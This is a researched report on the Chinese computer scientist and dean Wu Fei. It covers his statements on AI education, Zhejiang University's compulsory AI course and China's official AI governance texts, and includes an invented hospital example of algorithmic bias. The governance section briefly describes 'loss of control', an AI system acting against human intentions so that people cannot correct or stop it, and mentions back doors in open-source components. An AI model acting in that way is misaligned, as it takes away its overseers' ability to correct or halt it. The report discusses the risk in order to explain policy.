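# Wu Fei's public statements on AI governance, responsible AI and the relation between people and AI

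## Who Wu Fei is and where his public statements come from

Wu Fei (吴飞, born in 1973) is a Chinese computer scientist and the dean of the Undergraduate School at Zhejiang University in Hangzhou. He researches and teaches artificial intelligence and writes textbooks about it, and from 2018 to 2020 he led a working group of AI experts for China's Ministry of Education. In lectures, newspaper features and books, he has also discussed how people ought to live and work with AI. These remarks bear on AI governance, the laws, standards, institutions and habits by which a society steers how people build and use AI. Most of them concern education. He made the later ones after the arrival of large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next and can therefore answer questions, write prose and produce computer code. ChatGPT and the products of the Chinese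 company DeepSeek run on such models.

Another professor named 吴飞, a communication scholar and former dean of the College of Media and International Culture, works at the same university. That professor's staff page at Zhejiang University (2024) lists communication ethics as a research field and a joint post in the cybersecurity college, so a Chinese text on people and machines under that name may well not be by the computer scientist.

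### From multimedia research to the dean's office

Wu earned a bachelor's degree at Lanzhou University in 1996, a master's at the University of Macau in 1999 and a doctorate at Zhejiang University in 2002. These dates come from short biographies that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, added to its translation of a notice by China's Ministry of Education (2018). He seems to have spent his whole career in Hangzhou, apart from a year as a visiting scholar in Berkeley's statistics department in 2009 and 2010.

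His main field is cross-media computing, the analysis of text, images, sound and video together instead of one at a time. The team he leads goes back to about 2000, when its first members were trained by Pan Yunhe, a senior figure in Chinese AI who was then president of Zhejiang University, and the computer scientist Zhuang Yueting. The university says the team has worked in recent years on generative AI for education, the courts and scientific computing, with the work shared between models in the cloud and models on users' devices. Its prizes include one for a platform to support "smart justice", the Chinese term for the use of computing in the legal system. His statements about AI and society therefore come from someone who builds these systems, including some for schools and courts, where a bad output can harm a particular person.

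By the summer of 2018 he was deputy dean of the computer science school at Zhejiang University and director of the university's Artificial Intelligence Research Institute. He was still director in September 2022, when the university's *Prof. WU Fei* (2022) reported his Distinguished Teaching Award, a million-yuan prize. By June 2025 he was dean of the Undergraduate School, which runs the university's bachelor's teaching. That year the Undergraduate School launched AI STEP, a programme for building AI into undergraduate education.

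Wu had been teaching AI to large audiences for years before he moved from the laboratory to the dean's office, so the change was less abrupt than it appears from his titles. By 2021 his free online course on models and algorithms had drawn nearly 150,000 enrolments, according to the file with which Zhejiang University (浙江大学) nominated him for a teaching prize. That year six universities, including his own, opened a joint short programme called "AI+X" for students outside computer science, with Huawei, Baidu and the image-recognition company SenseTime as partners. About 300 students joined the first session, and 66 had a certificate by April 2022.

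### The ministry's expert group

Wu can sound like an official voice because of an advisory role that dates from 26 July 2018. The ministry announced an Artificial Intelligence Technology Innovation Expert Group that day to help carry out its action plan for AI in universities. The group's term ran from 1 August 2018 to 31 December 2020.

The group had two levels. The Advisory Group, about twenty people under Pan Yunhe, was to advise universities on training people in AI, on research and on cooperation with industry. Its members included university presidents and executives from Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Microsoft Research Asia. The Working Group, under Wu, was to "undertake the routine work of the Advisory Group", as the translation puts it, and to carry out special tasks and research on AI topics that the ministry assigned. Wu had two deputies, Huang Tiejun of Peking University and Li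 Bo of Beihang University.

Wu knew Pan, the group's head, well. Pan had been president of Zhejiang University from 1995 to 2006 and had helped to train the research team that Wu came to lead. He also headed a national advisory committee on strategy for "new-generation AI", the government's term since its 2017 national plan for the AI it promotes and regulates. Wu Zhaohui, the university's president in 2018, was also a member of the Advisory Group. Pan and Wu Fei were still working together after the expert group's term ended. In January 2021 the ministry was backing a series of textbooks on new-generation AI, with Pan in charge and Wu Fei as one of the main contributors.

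The notice sets out the Working Group's tasks, but no report, minutes or recommendations from the group have come to light, so it is unclear what it did. The tasks in the notice concern talent, research and industry, and the text does not mention ethics, safety or regulation. The phrase "special tasks" could have covered these subjects, but that would be a guess. The appointment is good evidence that the ministry trusted Wu to help organise AI in universities, but it does little to show that he helped write rules for AI.

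The 2021 prize file lists one more national role, as an expert on the guidelines for a major state research project on new-generation AI. In Chinese research funding, such guidelines set out the problems the state will pay researchers to solve, so this role too involves advising on what to develop.

Wu gave his 2019 lectures during his term at the ministry, and the biography printed with one of them mentions the post. The 2025 and 2026 press pieces appeared more than four years after that term ended, and in them he speaks as a dean.

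### What kind of record there is

His lectures are hard to recover. In January 2019 he gave a talk, *交叉汇聚推动人工智能创新发展* ("Convergence across disciplines drives AI innovation"), to researchers and administrators at a workshop on managing science-fund grants (Wu, 2019). The surviving slides begin with the mathematician David Hilbert's question of whether the axioms of arithmetic are consistent, then move to Kurt Gödel's answer that no sufficiently expressive formal system can be both consistent and complete. Slides like these preserve the definitions but not what the speaker said aloud, including any asides about his own views.

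Only an abstract is available for *从关联分析到因果推理* ("From correlation analysis to causal reasoning"; Wu, 2019), from a symposium in November of that year. It proposes combining symbolic reasoning, statistical learning and learning from experience so that a machine can work back from an observed result to its cause. The abstract does not connect this with governance, although a reader could, since people find it easier to check a system that can give causes. It should therefore not be quoted as a statement on governance.

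The most public of the lectures was an open online class on DeepSeek on 17 February 2025. This report relies on a listener's blog for its content, Quality Alchemist's *ZJU Public Online Course for DeepSeek Series* (2025). The blog's English notes give a fair idea of the order of topics but are a weak guide to Wu's wording.

Newspaper articles contain more of Wu's own words, but the reporter decides how much to quote and in what context. The fullest example is a Zhejiang Daily feature of June 2025 on the university's compulsory AI course, in which Ji Yuya (2025) quotes Wu directly several times. Much of the quoted material is a story about a chemistry student he did not know, who wrote to him in 2019 to ask how to use AI to make drugs and later asked to do a doctorate with him. Wu says he turned the student down without hesitation, because he could take only one doctoral student a year and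 the field is hard to enter from outside, but changed his mind after seeing the student's research. Here Wu speaks as a teacher to the parents, students and colleagues who read a provincial paper.

A more recent article needs more care because it contains only three short quotations from Wu Fei. *让AI回到“人”的尺度* ("Bringing AI back to a human scale"; Wu Yuexi, 2026) appeared on the news site Hangzhou Net in October 2026. The reporter, who shares Wu Fei's surname, is the source of the headline's apparent thesis about human-centred AI, the principle that AI should serve people's interests and leave final judgement with them. The article also covers an economist's view of why Hangzhou suits AI companies and a computer scientist's remarks at a conference the month before. It likens AI literacy, the knowledge, skills and ethical judgement a person needs to use AI well, to water in a farming society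 and electricity in an industrial one. It reports that comparison as current at the university, without naming a speaker. Wu Fei may well have made it, but the article does not prove that he did.

The university's own news service is a less direct source. Its English report on an education conference in Hangzhou, adapted from a Chinese original, paraphrases all of Wu's explanation of a new student centre (Zhejiang University, 2026). The report is adequate evidence of what the centre is meant to achieve, but it can't support an argument about his choice of words.

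Signed newspaper articles would be the best source for his opinions, because the author chooses both the subject and the words. A few brief searches for his byline in Guangming Daily and People's Daily, two national papers where Chinese academics often publish opinion pieces, found no articles. Such searches easily miss articles, and Science and Technology Daily still needs a separate search.

The remaining source is Wu's books, in which he writes at length under his own name. *人工智能初步* ("First steps in artificial intelligence") is a high-school textbook from December 2019, now used in more than ten provinces and municipalities. *人工智能导论：模型与算法* ("Introduction to AI: models and algorithms") is for university students. The prize file dates it to May 2020, but the 2022 profile dates it to the autumn of 2019. *走进人工智能* ("Into artificial intelligence") is for the general public and mixes technical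 basics with history and stories of people. There is also an audiobook for schoolchildren, which had been played more than 100,000 times by 2022. The books survive in full, unlike any of his lectures or interviews. But a textbook mostly sets out what a field agrees on, and a sentence on ethics in one may be there because the syllabus requires it.

The main dated items are these:

| Date | Item | Audience | What survives of his words |
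|---|---|---|---|
| 22 January 2019 | Lecture on AI across disciplines | Researchers and grant administrators | Wu's slides |
| November 2019 | Lecture on causal reasoning | Academic symposium | Wu's abstract |
| December 2019 | *人工智能初步* | High-school pupils | Full text in print |
| May 2020 | *人工智能导论：模型与算法* | University students | Full text in print |
| September 2022 | Profile for a teaching award | Readers of the university's news | A few quotations, in Zhejiang University's profile |
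| 17 February 2025 | Online lecture on DeepSeek | General public | Notes by Quality Alchemist |
| 11 June 2025 | Zhejiang Daily feature | Newspaper readers | Direct quotations, in Ji |
| 13 May 2026 | Conference report | Readers abroad | Paraphrase, in Zhejiang University's report |
| 27 October 2026 | Hangzhou Net article | Local readers | Three short quotations, in Wu Yuexi |

Wu's position may lead him to speak differently from an independent critic. When reporters ask him about AI at the university, they are asking about courses that his own office runs. His ministry post existed to help carry out a plan for more AI in universities, and three large AI companies were partners in a programme that he helped to start. His employer also monitors conduct. The 2021 prize file has an entry for breaches of the professional code for university teachers, which reads "none" in his case, though such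 a code may not cover opinions about AI. An official with a worry about AI might express it mildly, or raise it in a meeting but not in an interview. Wu might also have no such worry. He rarely chooses the topic, since a reporter writing about a new course has little reason to ask him about surveillance or about machines that people cannot switch off. His silence on a matter therefore doesn't prove that he agrees or disagrees with official policy.

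## What he says about people and AI

Wu Fei's most recent and bluntest remarks on this subject appear in Wu Yuexi's Hangzhou Net article of October 2026. Wu Fei says that without AI "we will struggle to move a step", and that teaching across disciplines lets students find where AI meets their own field. He also wants young people to "hold to the bottom line of civilisation and cultivate a humanist spirit".

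Wu Yuexi writes, without quoting him directly, that Wu Fei has turned his attention to "ethical norms and value guidance" now that AI is moving into robots. The article gives no date or occasion for the remarks. Wu Fei's own words on ethics are only twelve Chinese characters long and specify no particular limit. They are general enough to fit both a ban on cheating in exams and a ban on weapons that choose their own targets.

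### The argument behind the remarks

Several of his texts together offer a better argument than this, starting from the kind of technology he takes AI to be. In *Book Review*, a notice of a textbook he edited with Pan Yunhe, Wu (2024) likens AI to the combustion engine and electricity, which improved almost every other technology. He therefore makes for himself the electricity half of the comparison that Wu Yuexi credits to the university.

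If AI is like that, chemists, museum curators and judges will all encounter it in their work, and a few specialists can't decide for all of them how to use it. Before the compulsory course existed, according to Ji, more than ten of the university's colleges had phoned Wu to ask for computer scientists to teach their students. "Whatever society needs, we teach," he told Ji, adding that it would be wrong for everyone outside to be talking about AI while students couldn't learn it on campus. The calls stopped once pilot classes opened in 2024, though he expected the general course to create new demand in each field.

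The last step is that people who understand AI can direct it. He doesn't argue for this step in these texts. It is inferred from the order of his lists, which put understanding first and ethics later. His 2019 lecture slides suggest why the step might seem obvious to him. Wu heads several of them with Confucius's saying that a craftsman who wants to do good work must first sharpen his tools, and then asks where the tool of intelligence comes from. The slides also include a definition of AI as human or biological intelligence with a machine as its carrier. On this view AI is a tool that people use, and because a tool does not choose its job, whoever masters it is in charge of it. This assumption was easier to make in 2019, before companies sold AI agents that plan and carry out tasks by themselves.

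The comparison with electricity can also weaken his case. Most people use electricity safely without understanding it, because there are wiring codes, fuses and inspectors. An enabling technology might therefore need good rules and a small number of experts, but no compulsory course.

The argument still holds because AI, unlike an electrical socket, can give false answers. Zhejiang University's *Does AI outperform teachers, or is it the other way around?* (2026), an article about a collection of teaching cases, describes instructors who were building a programming assistant for the mathematics department and found that some of its answers sounded convincing but failed when they checked the logic. No automatic safeguard catches such errors, so somebody has to notice them, usually the user. AI literacy in this sense is closer to learning to read than to learning about wiring, and it is a real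 means of AI governance, but it only covers what a user can see. A well-taught patient may question a diagnosis but cannot inspect the data from which the hospital's system learned. That requires institutions with access to the data and the power to use that access.

### Governing AI well

AI STEP aims to teach students to understand AI, use it, innovate with it and govern it well (善治AI). For the first three aims, students learn roughly how a neural network produces an answer. A neural network is a program that adjusts millions of internal numbers until its outputs fit its training examples. Students then use such systems in coursework and may make something new with them, as Wu's chemistry student did in drug design.

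Wu Yuexi lists the fourth aim without defining it. In June 2025, when the programme was new, Ji described its work as courses and textbooks, AI literacy for staff and students, practical and creative ability, large models for particular disciplines, and support for teaching and research. Governance could fall under AI literacy, but Ji's list doesn't mention it.

The joint "AI+X" programme is now a micro-major, a short course of at least 15 credits with its own certificate. Its teaching plan, Zhejiang University's *2025 年“AI + X”微专业培养方案* (2025), has the same first three aims as AI STEP. The fourth is 恪守人与人造物关系, roughly "to keep strictly to the relation between people and the things they make". Nothing shows that Wu chose the phrase, but it suggests his colleagues believed that people make AI and should not end up serving it. The plan divides the courses into foundations, core subjects, cross-disciplinary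 subjects and industrial practice, with no group for the fourth aim. Students are assessed mainly by a written examination taken in person, which is a sensible test of whether they understand AI but doesn't show well how they will behave with it.

"Keeping to a relation" and "governing" are also different demands. A first-year student can keep to a relation with AI by declaring its use in an essay and checking what it wrote. Governing AI means having authority over what others do with it. Fifteen years later, the same student might run a hospital department and have to decide whether a diagnostic system may send patients home without a doctor's signature. Knowing how the system works would help, but it would help at least as much to know who is liable, how tired staff behave at night and whether anyone will report a mistake. If "govern" in AI STEP is meant seriously, much of the necessary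 teaching lies outside AI courses, in law, management and medicine.

*走进人工智能*, Wu's book for the general public, has four mottoes: know its meaning, grasp its principles, keep its rules, put it into practice. The third, 守其则, is similarly ambiguous. It probably refers to rules of conduct, since 守 is the ordinary verb for obeying and the second motto already covers principles. But 则 can also mean a law of nature, so the motto could refer to the regularities by which AI works. The book description printed beside Ji's article does not specify which rules are meant. It says the book gives equal weight to the scientific and the humanist spirit, but does not include ethics among the four subjects it lists.

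The same verb appears in Wu's October appeal to "hold to" civilisation's bottom line and in the AI+X plan. In all three places, ethics means keeping to limits that somebody has already set. The student has no part in setting them and gets no advice on what to do when a rule is missing or bad, which must happen often with a technology this new. "Governing AI well" is the only one of these phrases broad enough to include that. The wording of slogans is weak evidence of what Wu thinks, but slogans make up most of what he has said about ethics so far.

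Wu's textbook with Pan is a more solid commitment. The eighth of its ten chapters covers the ethics and security of AI, and Wu names "ethical cultivation" among the qualities the book should develop. It is the set text for the introductory AI course in the education ministry's "101 Plan", a pilot reform of undergraduate computer science, so the chapter reaches people who will go on to build AI systems. Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, who is well known for warning that people could lose control of advanced AI, was one of the book's reviewers, but this is not evidence that Wu shares his concern.

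In 2024 the university also published a "red book" on AI literacy for university students, *大学生人工智能素养红皮书(2024版)*, which Ji calls the first from a Chinese university. Ji doesn't describe its contents, and the title alone doesn't show what standard of ethical judgement the university expects.

### The lecture and the compulsory course

Wu presented the university's compulsory AI course to a general audience in his DeepSeek lecture. According to its title, the lecture looked back at the three schools of AI and made a case for general education. Quality Alchemist's notes say that he began with symbolism, which builds intelligence from explicit rules and logic, connectionism, which trains neural networks on data, and behaviourism, in which a system learns by acting and getting feedback. He then named algorithms, data and computing power as the keys to success, and cited the computer scientist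 Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson", that general methods which exploit more computing power work best in the end.

Wu then presented DeepSeek as a way past the limits on computing power. He discussed its V3 model, a "mixture of experts" in which only some parts of the network work on any given piece of text. He also explained that its R1 model learned to reason through large-scale trial and error with rewards, and that smaller models can acquire such reasoning by training on a larger model's output. He finished with the course, the need for teaching materials and a four-line verse about education, industry and innovation.

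Sutton's lesson fits poorly with the idea that understanding brings control. It implies that the best systems have the least human knowledge built into them. Someone may then know exactly how a model was trained and still have no idea why it gave a particular answer. Wu may have addressed this in the lecture, but the notes don't mention it.

The notes also contain no statement by Wu on jobs, on whether machines can be creative or on how people and machines should share work, and a brief search found none. His closest remark, that AI's power lies in speeding up research, is about what scientists can do with AI. Ji's article includes a slogan about turning people who are good at studying into people who can create, but doesn't say who said it.

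The course began that spring for students who had entered in 2024. It had three versions: A for science, engineering, agriculture and medicine, B for the social sciences, and C for the humanities and arts. Nearly 3,000 students took it in 58 classes. The 67 teachers came from 29 colleges, and only a few were computer scientists. They shared textbooks, slides, practical exercises and examinations, and each had to bring in their own discipline. Students could move up to a harder version, and one student of Japanese switched from C to B because he wanted to write code.

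Ji's descriptions of the classes make the plan seem less strange than it sounds. Mao Ruohan, who studies museums and had to learn the material from scratch, spent five or six hours preparing each 90-minute class. The leader of the C course used to say that the team was ready only if Mao could teach from its slides. Zhuang Shulin, a professor of environmental science, explained deep neural networks using the example of buying and cooking vegetables, while Wu and a teaching inspector listened. Tang Tan, another teacher on the C course, thought its main use was to take the magic out of AI. That is a modest but good aim, because people who think a machine is magic are unlikely to question its output.

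Version C was meant to teach students to think critically about AI, version B to solve problems with it, and version A to create new knowledge. So students of literature and art, who took C, had the goal closest to judgement, while future doctors and engineers, who are more likely to build or run systems that can hurt someone, took A, which aimed at discovery. The A classes may well have discussed ethics even though their stated goal didn't mention it. But a panel about other universities beside Ji's article mentions a seminar on AI safety and ethics in the compulsory course at Beihang University in Beijing, and Ji reports nothing similar for Zhejiang.

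There was clear demand for the course. Between September and December 2024 the course team surveyed 901 randomly chosen new students. Of these, 85.64% had never studied AI, and about 95% thought it necessary to study it. More than 70% of science and information students wanted skills such as programming, and more than 80% of humanities and medical students hoped that AI would help their careers. The course has kept growing. By June 2026 there were five levels, A to E, and more than 220 courses combining AI with other subjects, as Wu Yuexi and Zhou Yiying (2026) reported in *新增3个前沿专业、招生大类内专业任选……* ("Three new frontier majors, free choice of major within admission groups…").

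These figures measure how many people the course reached and how many wanted it, but not whether anyone's judgement improved. To find that out, the university would have to give students plausible but faulty AI answers before and after the course and count how many they caught.

### If students let AI do the thinking

If the course succeeds and students use AI for everything, they may lose the judgement on which Wu's argument depends. Wang Meihua's (2026) column on the People's Daily newspaper site, *如果AI代替我们来思考* ("If AI thinks in our place"), starts from teachers' complaints that homework and dissertations show obvious signs of AI. Wang accepts that the abacus, the calculator and the search engine all spared people mental work without ruining them. Generative AI is different, in Wang's view, because it takes over composing and reasoning. Wang argues that understanding comes from working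 through a hard book, and compares skipping to the conclusion to eating bread that someone else has chewed. AI can also present a slanted account as objective and complete, and a reader who is out of practice is less likely to notice. Wei Kai, who directs the AI institute at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, gives a similar warning in an interview on the same page.

Neither of them offers measurements, and comparing the mind to a muscle proves little. But the worry is serious for Wu in particular, because educated people are his remedy and he is putting AI into their education. "We will struggle to move a step" is meant as a reason to learn AI, but taken literally, it also describes a student who can't stop using AI for long enough to check it.

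I found no reply from Wu, though this search was also brief. His opponents could cite the 2024 notice, in which Wu insists that nobody truly learns AI without "hands-on training for solving real problems". By that standard, a student who has a model solve the problem hasn't learned. The same notice recommends a language model that the university developed with the book's publisher and others to answer questions about the book.

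Zhejiang University describes a tutor based on its WisdomBot model that keeps asking students "Why?" and "What if…?" and leaves them to reach the conclusion. This is a sound design and probably helps students who want to learn, but a tired student with an essay due soon can still use another chatbot to write it.

Liang Zheng, an AI governance specialist at Tsinghua University, gives worse advice in the People's Daily interview. He says that people must remain the decision-makers and should build on their strengths, handing what they are bad at to AI as early as possible. That may suit a professor, but a first-year student is bad at nearly everything a university teaches. One chore Liang would give to AI is sorting through the literature, which is also how newcomers learn who disagrees with whom.

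The best defence of Wu's position is how he staffed the course. Telling whether a proposed drug molecule is stable takes knowledge of chemistry, not of how neural networks work, and people who knew mathematics caught the mathematics assistant's mistakes. Most of the judgement that people need when they use AI is therefore knowledge of their own subject, so it makes sense for a museum scholar to teach AI to humanities students. But students must get that knowledge at least partly through work they do without AI, and they take the compulsory course in their first year, when they have the least of it. Since 2024 the university has paid for 212 classroom research projects on AI in teaching, and some of them measure how generative AI affects what students learn. Those measurements would be better evidence on this objection than any enrolment figure.

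## Algorithm and data risks, human control and China's official principles

Classroom research can show whether students still think for themselves when they use AI, but not whether a hospital's model makes more mistakes with some patients than with others, or whether staff could stop it if it went wrong. Chinese officials have written about such risks since 2017, in far more detail than Wu Fei has. Their documents set out the government's stated aims for AI, the risks it sees and the remedies it proposes.

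### The official documents since 2017

The State Council, China's cabinet, issued its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on 20 July 2017 (in English in DigiChina's *Full Translation*, 2017). The plan is mainly about development, but it also has a timetable for rules. According to *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives*, a study by MERICS, a Berlin institute that researches China, the government promised a first set of laws, ethical norms and security assessments by 2025 and a comprehensive system by 2030. The stated aim was to "ensure the safe, reliable and controllable development of AI". The government also wanted codes of conduct for the people who design AI products.

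In June 2019 a national committee of AI and public policy experts published eight principles. The committee's Chinese text lists harmony, fairness, inclusion, privacy, safety and controllability, shared responsibility, open cooperation and "agile governance", which means adjusting the rules as the technology changes. One aim of the harmony principle is for AI to increase the common well-being of humanity. China Daily's *New principles in place for future AI growth* sums up the goal as "safe, controllable and responsible use".

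The same committee issued ethical norms in September 2021, with six basic requirements. One gives people the right to decline an AI service, to leave it at any time and to halt the system, so that AI always stays under human control. Another is better ethical literacy, which means people should learn about AI ethics and neither play down nor exaggerate the risks. Ethical literacy is the part of the national principles closest to Wu Fei's own work. China then presented the same ideas internationally in its Global AI Governance Initiative, which Fudan Development Institute's *Balancing AI Innovation and Security in China* dates to October 2023. In it, the government gave development and security equal weight and repeated the demand for human control.

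Breaking these principles carries no penalty. Binding rules came separately, usually for one kind of service at a time. The lawyers Xie Shipo, Ren Zhengqi and Zhou Langxi (2026) survey them in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* ("A full view of China's AI regulations"), starting with the rules on recommendation algorithms that took effect in March 2022. A company whose algorithm can sway public opinion must file it with the authorities and assess its safety. It may not use customers' habits to charge them unreasonably different prices, and it must let them turn off personal recommendations. Rules followed in 2023 for synthetic images and voices, and in 2026 for AI services that imitate a person.

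Since 2024 the national standards committee for cybersecurity has also published a yearly AI Safety Governance Framework, which is guidance without legal force. Version 2.0, from September 2025, gave new prominence to loss of control, the risk that an AI system acts against human intentions and people cannot correct or stop it. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) saw growing concern about this risk and about the abuse of open-source models. China Daily reported that the committee had added a principle on preventing loss of control. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory called the change a "major leap" and wrote that the framework was meant to protect national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival.

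Xi Jinping repeated the demand at the 2026 World AI Conference, saying AI must always remain under human control. Ren Shaobo (2026) quotes the speech in *以伦理治理引领人工智能时代高等教育变革* ("Leading change in higher education in the age of AI through ethical governance"). Version 3.0 of the framework came out on 14 September 2026. Xinhuanet's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the official announcement, describes the framework as people-centred and names "safe and controllable" as a guiding principle.

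The ethics review measures, which ten government departments issued on a trial basis in April 2026, affect daily practice most. Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026) says reviewers are to consider human well-being, fairness and controllability, and to ask how developers chose their training data and what they did to prevent bias. Institutions conduct the first review themselves, an arrangement that Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* traces to rules from 2023.

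The 2025 draft of the measures covered universities as well as companies, so it would require Wu Fei's employer to review its own AI work. According to the note on the draft in CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, a review should rule out both danger to human life and harm to the Communist Party-led social order. "Safe" therefore also has a political meaning in Chinese official usage.

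In May 2026 the industry ministry started a pilot program for AI ethics review in provinces that already host national AI zones. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) cites algorithmic discrimination and emotional dependence on AI as reasons for the program. Local authorities are to help set up ethics committees and try out reviews. SESEC's *MIIT Launched Pilot Program for AI Ethics Review* says they should also produce more than five standards and a database of risk cases.

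### What "safe and controllable" requires in practice

"Safe and controllable" (安全可控) is the standard official phrase for AI that works reliably and stays under human control. If a hospital wanted a model to sort incoming patients by urgency, for example, meeting this standard would involve a series of routine tasks.

The developer has to test the model on patients like the hospital's own, and again after an update or a move to another ward. Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies describes this approach in China National Radio's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) ("What version 3.0 of the framework focuses on"). Companies assess themselves, third parties check the results and regulators do spot checks. The policy depends on testing, but in the same article Wang Zhiwei, an official at a centre under the internet regulator, admits that routine professional tests are still lacking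 for polluted training data, back doors in open-source components and the strength of a model's safeguards.

The hospital also needs records. The legal scholar Zhu Yue (2025), in *人工智能时代的科技伦理* ("Technology ethics in the age of AI"), quotes a clause of the draft measures that requires logs of data, algorithms, models and systems, so that investigators can find the faulty step and the person responsible. If a patient with a heart attack waits three hours, the logs should show whether a nurse entered the wrong symptom, whether last week's update changed the ranking, or whether the training data contained too few such cases.

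Somebody must also be able to overrule the model. A nurse should be able to move a patient up the list, and a manager should be able to switch the system off. Such a right does little good if forty people are waiting and the hospital counts every correction as a delay. For highly autonomous systems that make decisions affecting safety or health, the measures add a second review by outside experts. According to China Electronics News (中国电子报), the experts have 30 days to respond, and follow-up checks normally come no more than six months apart.

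Responsibility has to be settled in advance; otherwise the supplier, the hospital and the doctor can each blame the other two. Under version 3.0, companies bear the main duty from design until they withdraw the product.

The engineering this requires is harder than the official wording suggests. Wu Wenjun, Huang Tiejun and Gong Ke (2020) surveyed it in *中国人工智能的伦理原则及其治理技术发展* ("Ethical principles and governance technology development of AI in China"). Huang had been Wu Fei's deputy in the education ministry's working group. The survey divides the work into testing a model's outputs, proving mathematically that it meets a specification, explaining its inner workings and tracing its history. Testing can't cover every possible input. A mathematical proof could in principle, but according to the survey, the methods of 2020 were too immature for large modern networks.

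### An invented example of bias

Even a well-tested system can be unfair if the testers report only an average. The following numbers are invented. Suppose that the hospital's model handles 10,000 patients, of whom 9,000 speak standard Mandarin and 1,000 speak a local dialect. It makes mistakes with 5% of the Mandarin speakers and 20% of the dialect speakers. That is 450 mistakes in the larger group and 200 in the smaller one, or 650 altogether:

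0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 20% = 6.5%

Dialect speakers are four times as likely as other patients to get a wrong result, but the system can look acceptable if a report gives only the overall error rate of 6.5%. They make up a tenth of the patients but get almost a third of the wrong results. This is algorithmic bias, which means systematically worse or less fair results for some groups because of a system's data or design.

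The average also gives the developer a poor incentive, because a team rewarded for improving it will work on Mandarin. Reducing the error rate for Mandarin speakers from 5% to 4% prevents 90 mistakes. To prevent as many among dialect speakers, the developer would have to cut their rate from 20% to 11%, which probably means collecting many new recordings.

Leaving dialect out of the data doesn't solve this, because the model may still do badly with dialect speakers and nobody can then calculate the 20%. To find the gap, the hospital has to record which group a patient belongs to, which puts the principles of fairness and privacy in tension. Wu Wenjun and his co-authors list several definitions of fairness, including equal treatment of groups and similar decisions for similar individuals. They report that some of the definitions conflict and that there is no agreement on which is best. An official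 demand for fairness therefore leaves whoever carries out the review with the hard choice of which definition to apply.

Even an AI-literate patient can't see this pattern, because it appears only when someone has all the results and divides them by group. An AI-literate engineer or hospital manager would know to ask for that breakdown, but would still need a reason to ask.

### What Wu Fei has said about these risks

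Wu Fei came closest to these subjects in a talk on 10 October 2026, at an event about robots and online culture on his campus. The university and the education committee of the provincial Communist Party organised the event. Wu Yuexi reported on it in *当具身智能遇见网络文明* (2026) ("When embodied intelligence meets online civilisation"). Embodied intelligence is AI that senses and acts in the physical world through a robot. The report gives Wu Fei's subject as the ethical norms of AI, including "ethical boundaries", but does not quote him or specify any boundaries.

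It does, however, cast doubt on whether his best-known line on ethics is in his own words. Wu Yuexi's summary of the talk has Wu Fei guiding young people to hold to the bottom line of civilisation and cultivate a humanist spirit. Wu Yuexi's later article, from 27 October, puts exactly the same Chinese words in quotation marks. The quotation very probably comes from the talk, but the phrasing could be the reporter's or the organisers'. It is safer to treat it as a fair summary of his message than as a sentence he composed.

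An older article that Wu co-wrote, *Towards a new generation of artificial intelligence in China* (Wu, Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2020), introduced the 2017 plan to readers of *Nature Machine Intelligence*. The fifteen authors, who wrote as people involved in the plan, included his mentor Pan Yunhe and researchers at ByteDance and Meituan. The abstract lists "exploring ethical issues" among the challenges the plan addresses, after retaining talent and advancing basic research.

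The full article requires a subscription, but its reference list is public. Three consecutive entries are the survey by Wu Wenjun and his co-authors, a method for finding and reducing algorithmic bias, and a method for training models on private data. The article's authors evidently knew of the risks to fairness and privacy, and their choice of references suggests an interest in technical remedies. But citing the survey does not show that Wu Fei shares its opinions.

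Otherwise, the sources checked contain no statement by Wu on opaque models, biased or leaked data, false output, responsibility for harm, or whether safety should ever slow development. This is weak evidence that he has not addressed these subjects, because it rests on only three searches on his name, none of them about false output, and the ethics and security chapter of his textbook with Pan may well cover several of them.

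### His words beside the official texts

| Point | Official position | Wu Fei's dated words | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-centred purpose | AI for the common well-being of humanity (2019); people-centred (September 2026) | "Cultivate a humanist spirit" (27 October 2026, as Wu Yuexi reports it) | Agreement, in general terms |
| Data and algorithm risks | Fairness and privacy (2019); review of training data and bias (April 2026) | "Exploring ethical issues" (2020, joint abstract), with no position on a particular risk | No statement found |
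| Human control | A right to halt AI systems (2021); prevention of loss of control (2025) | None | No statement found |
| Development against safety | Equal weight (2023 and September 2026) | Without AI "we will struggle to move a step" (27 October 2026) | Difference of emphasis |

Disagreement appears nowhere in the table. The agreement on purpose says little, since hardly anybody argues in public for AI that works against people.

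The difference over development is real but easy to exaggerate, since Wu Fei was explaining why students need to learn AI. Officials and their advisers also tend to deny that there is a conflict. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, wrote in its *人工智能安全治理蓝皮书* (2026) ("Blue book on AI safety governance") that industry needs a "safety core" inside its "development flywheel". Zeng Tieyong, a mathematician who works on AI, told China Daily that clear baseline rules leave industry enough room to innovate.

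These are reasonable hopes, but they don't help an official decide what to do about a useful product with a worrying test result. The expert review is a more informative example because a company may have to wait 30 days for it, so safety slows development slightly. Wu Fei's opinion of such a delay would tell readers more than another general statement about balance.

### Education or regulation

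Wu Fei may rely more on education than on regulation. Almost all his public statements about living with AI concern courses, textbooks and teachers, and no proposal of his for a law, an inspection or a penalty has been found. Legal scholars at his university have proposed regulation, releasing a draft AI law of 99 articles on 24 September 2026. Its central idea, according to Chen Qingyuan (2026) in *浙大版人工智能法专家建议稿发布* ("Zhejiang University's expert draft of an AI law released"), is that regulators should match a system's power to act and its reliability to the importance of its task.

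Still, education and regulation overlap in official policy. The 2021 norms call for ethical literacy, the 2026 measures provide for public education and courses to train ethics specialists, and the pilot includes regular ethics classes. A dean who builds AI courses is doing part of what the government wants. Wu Fei may leave the rest to lawyers, as most deans would.

The invented hospital would be a good test of whether Wu disagrees with the official texts. He could say whether the law should make the hospital publish separate error rates for each group and pay for an independent check before using the model. If he thought well-trained doctors made such a law unnecessary, he would disagree with the texts in substance. If he supported it, the apparent difference would be a division of labour.

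### Loss of control

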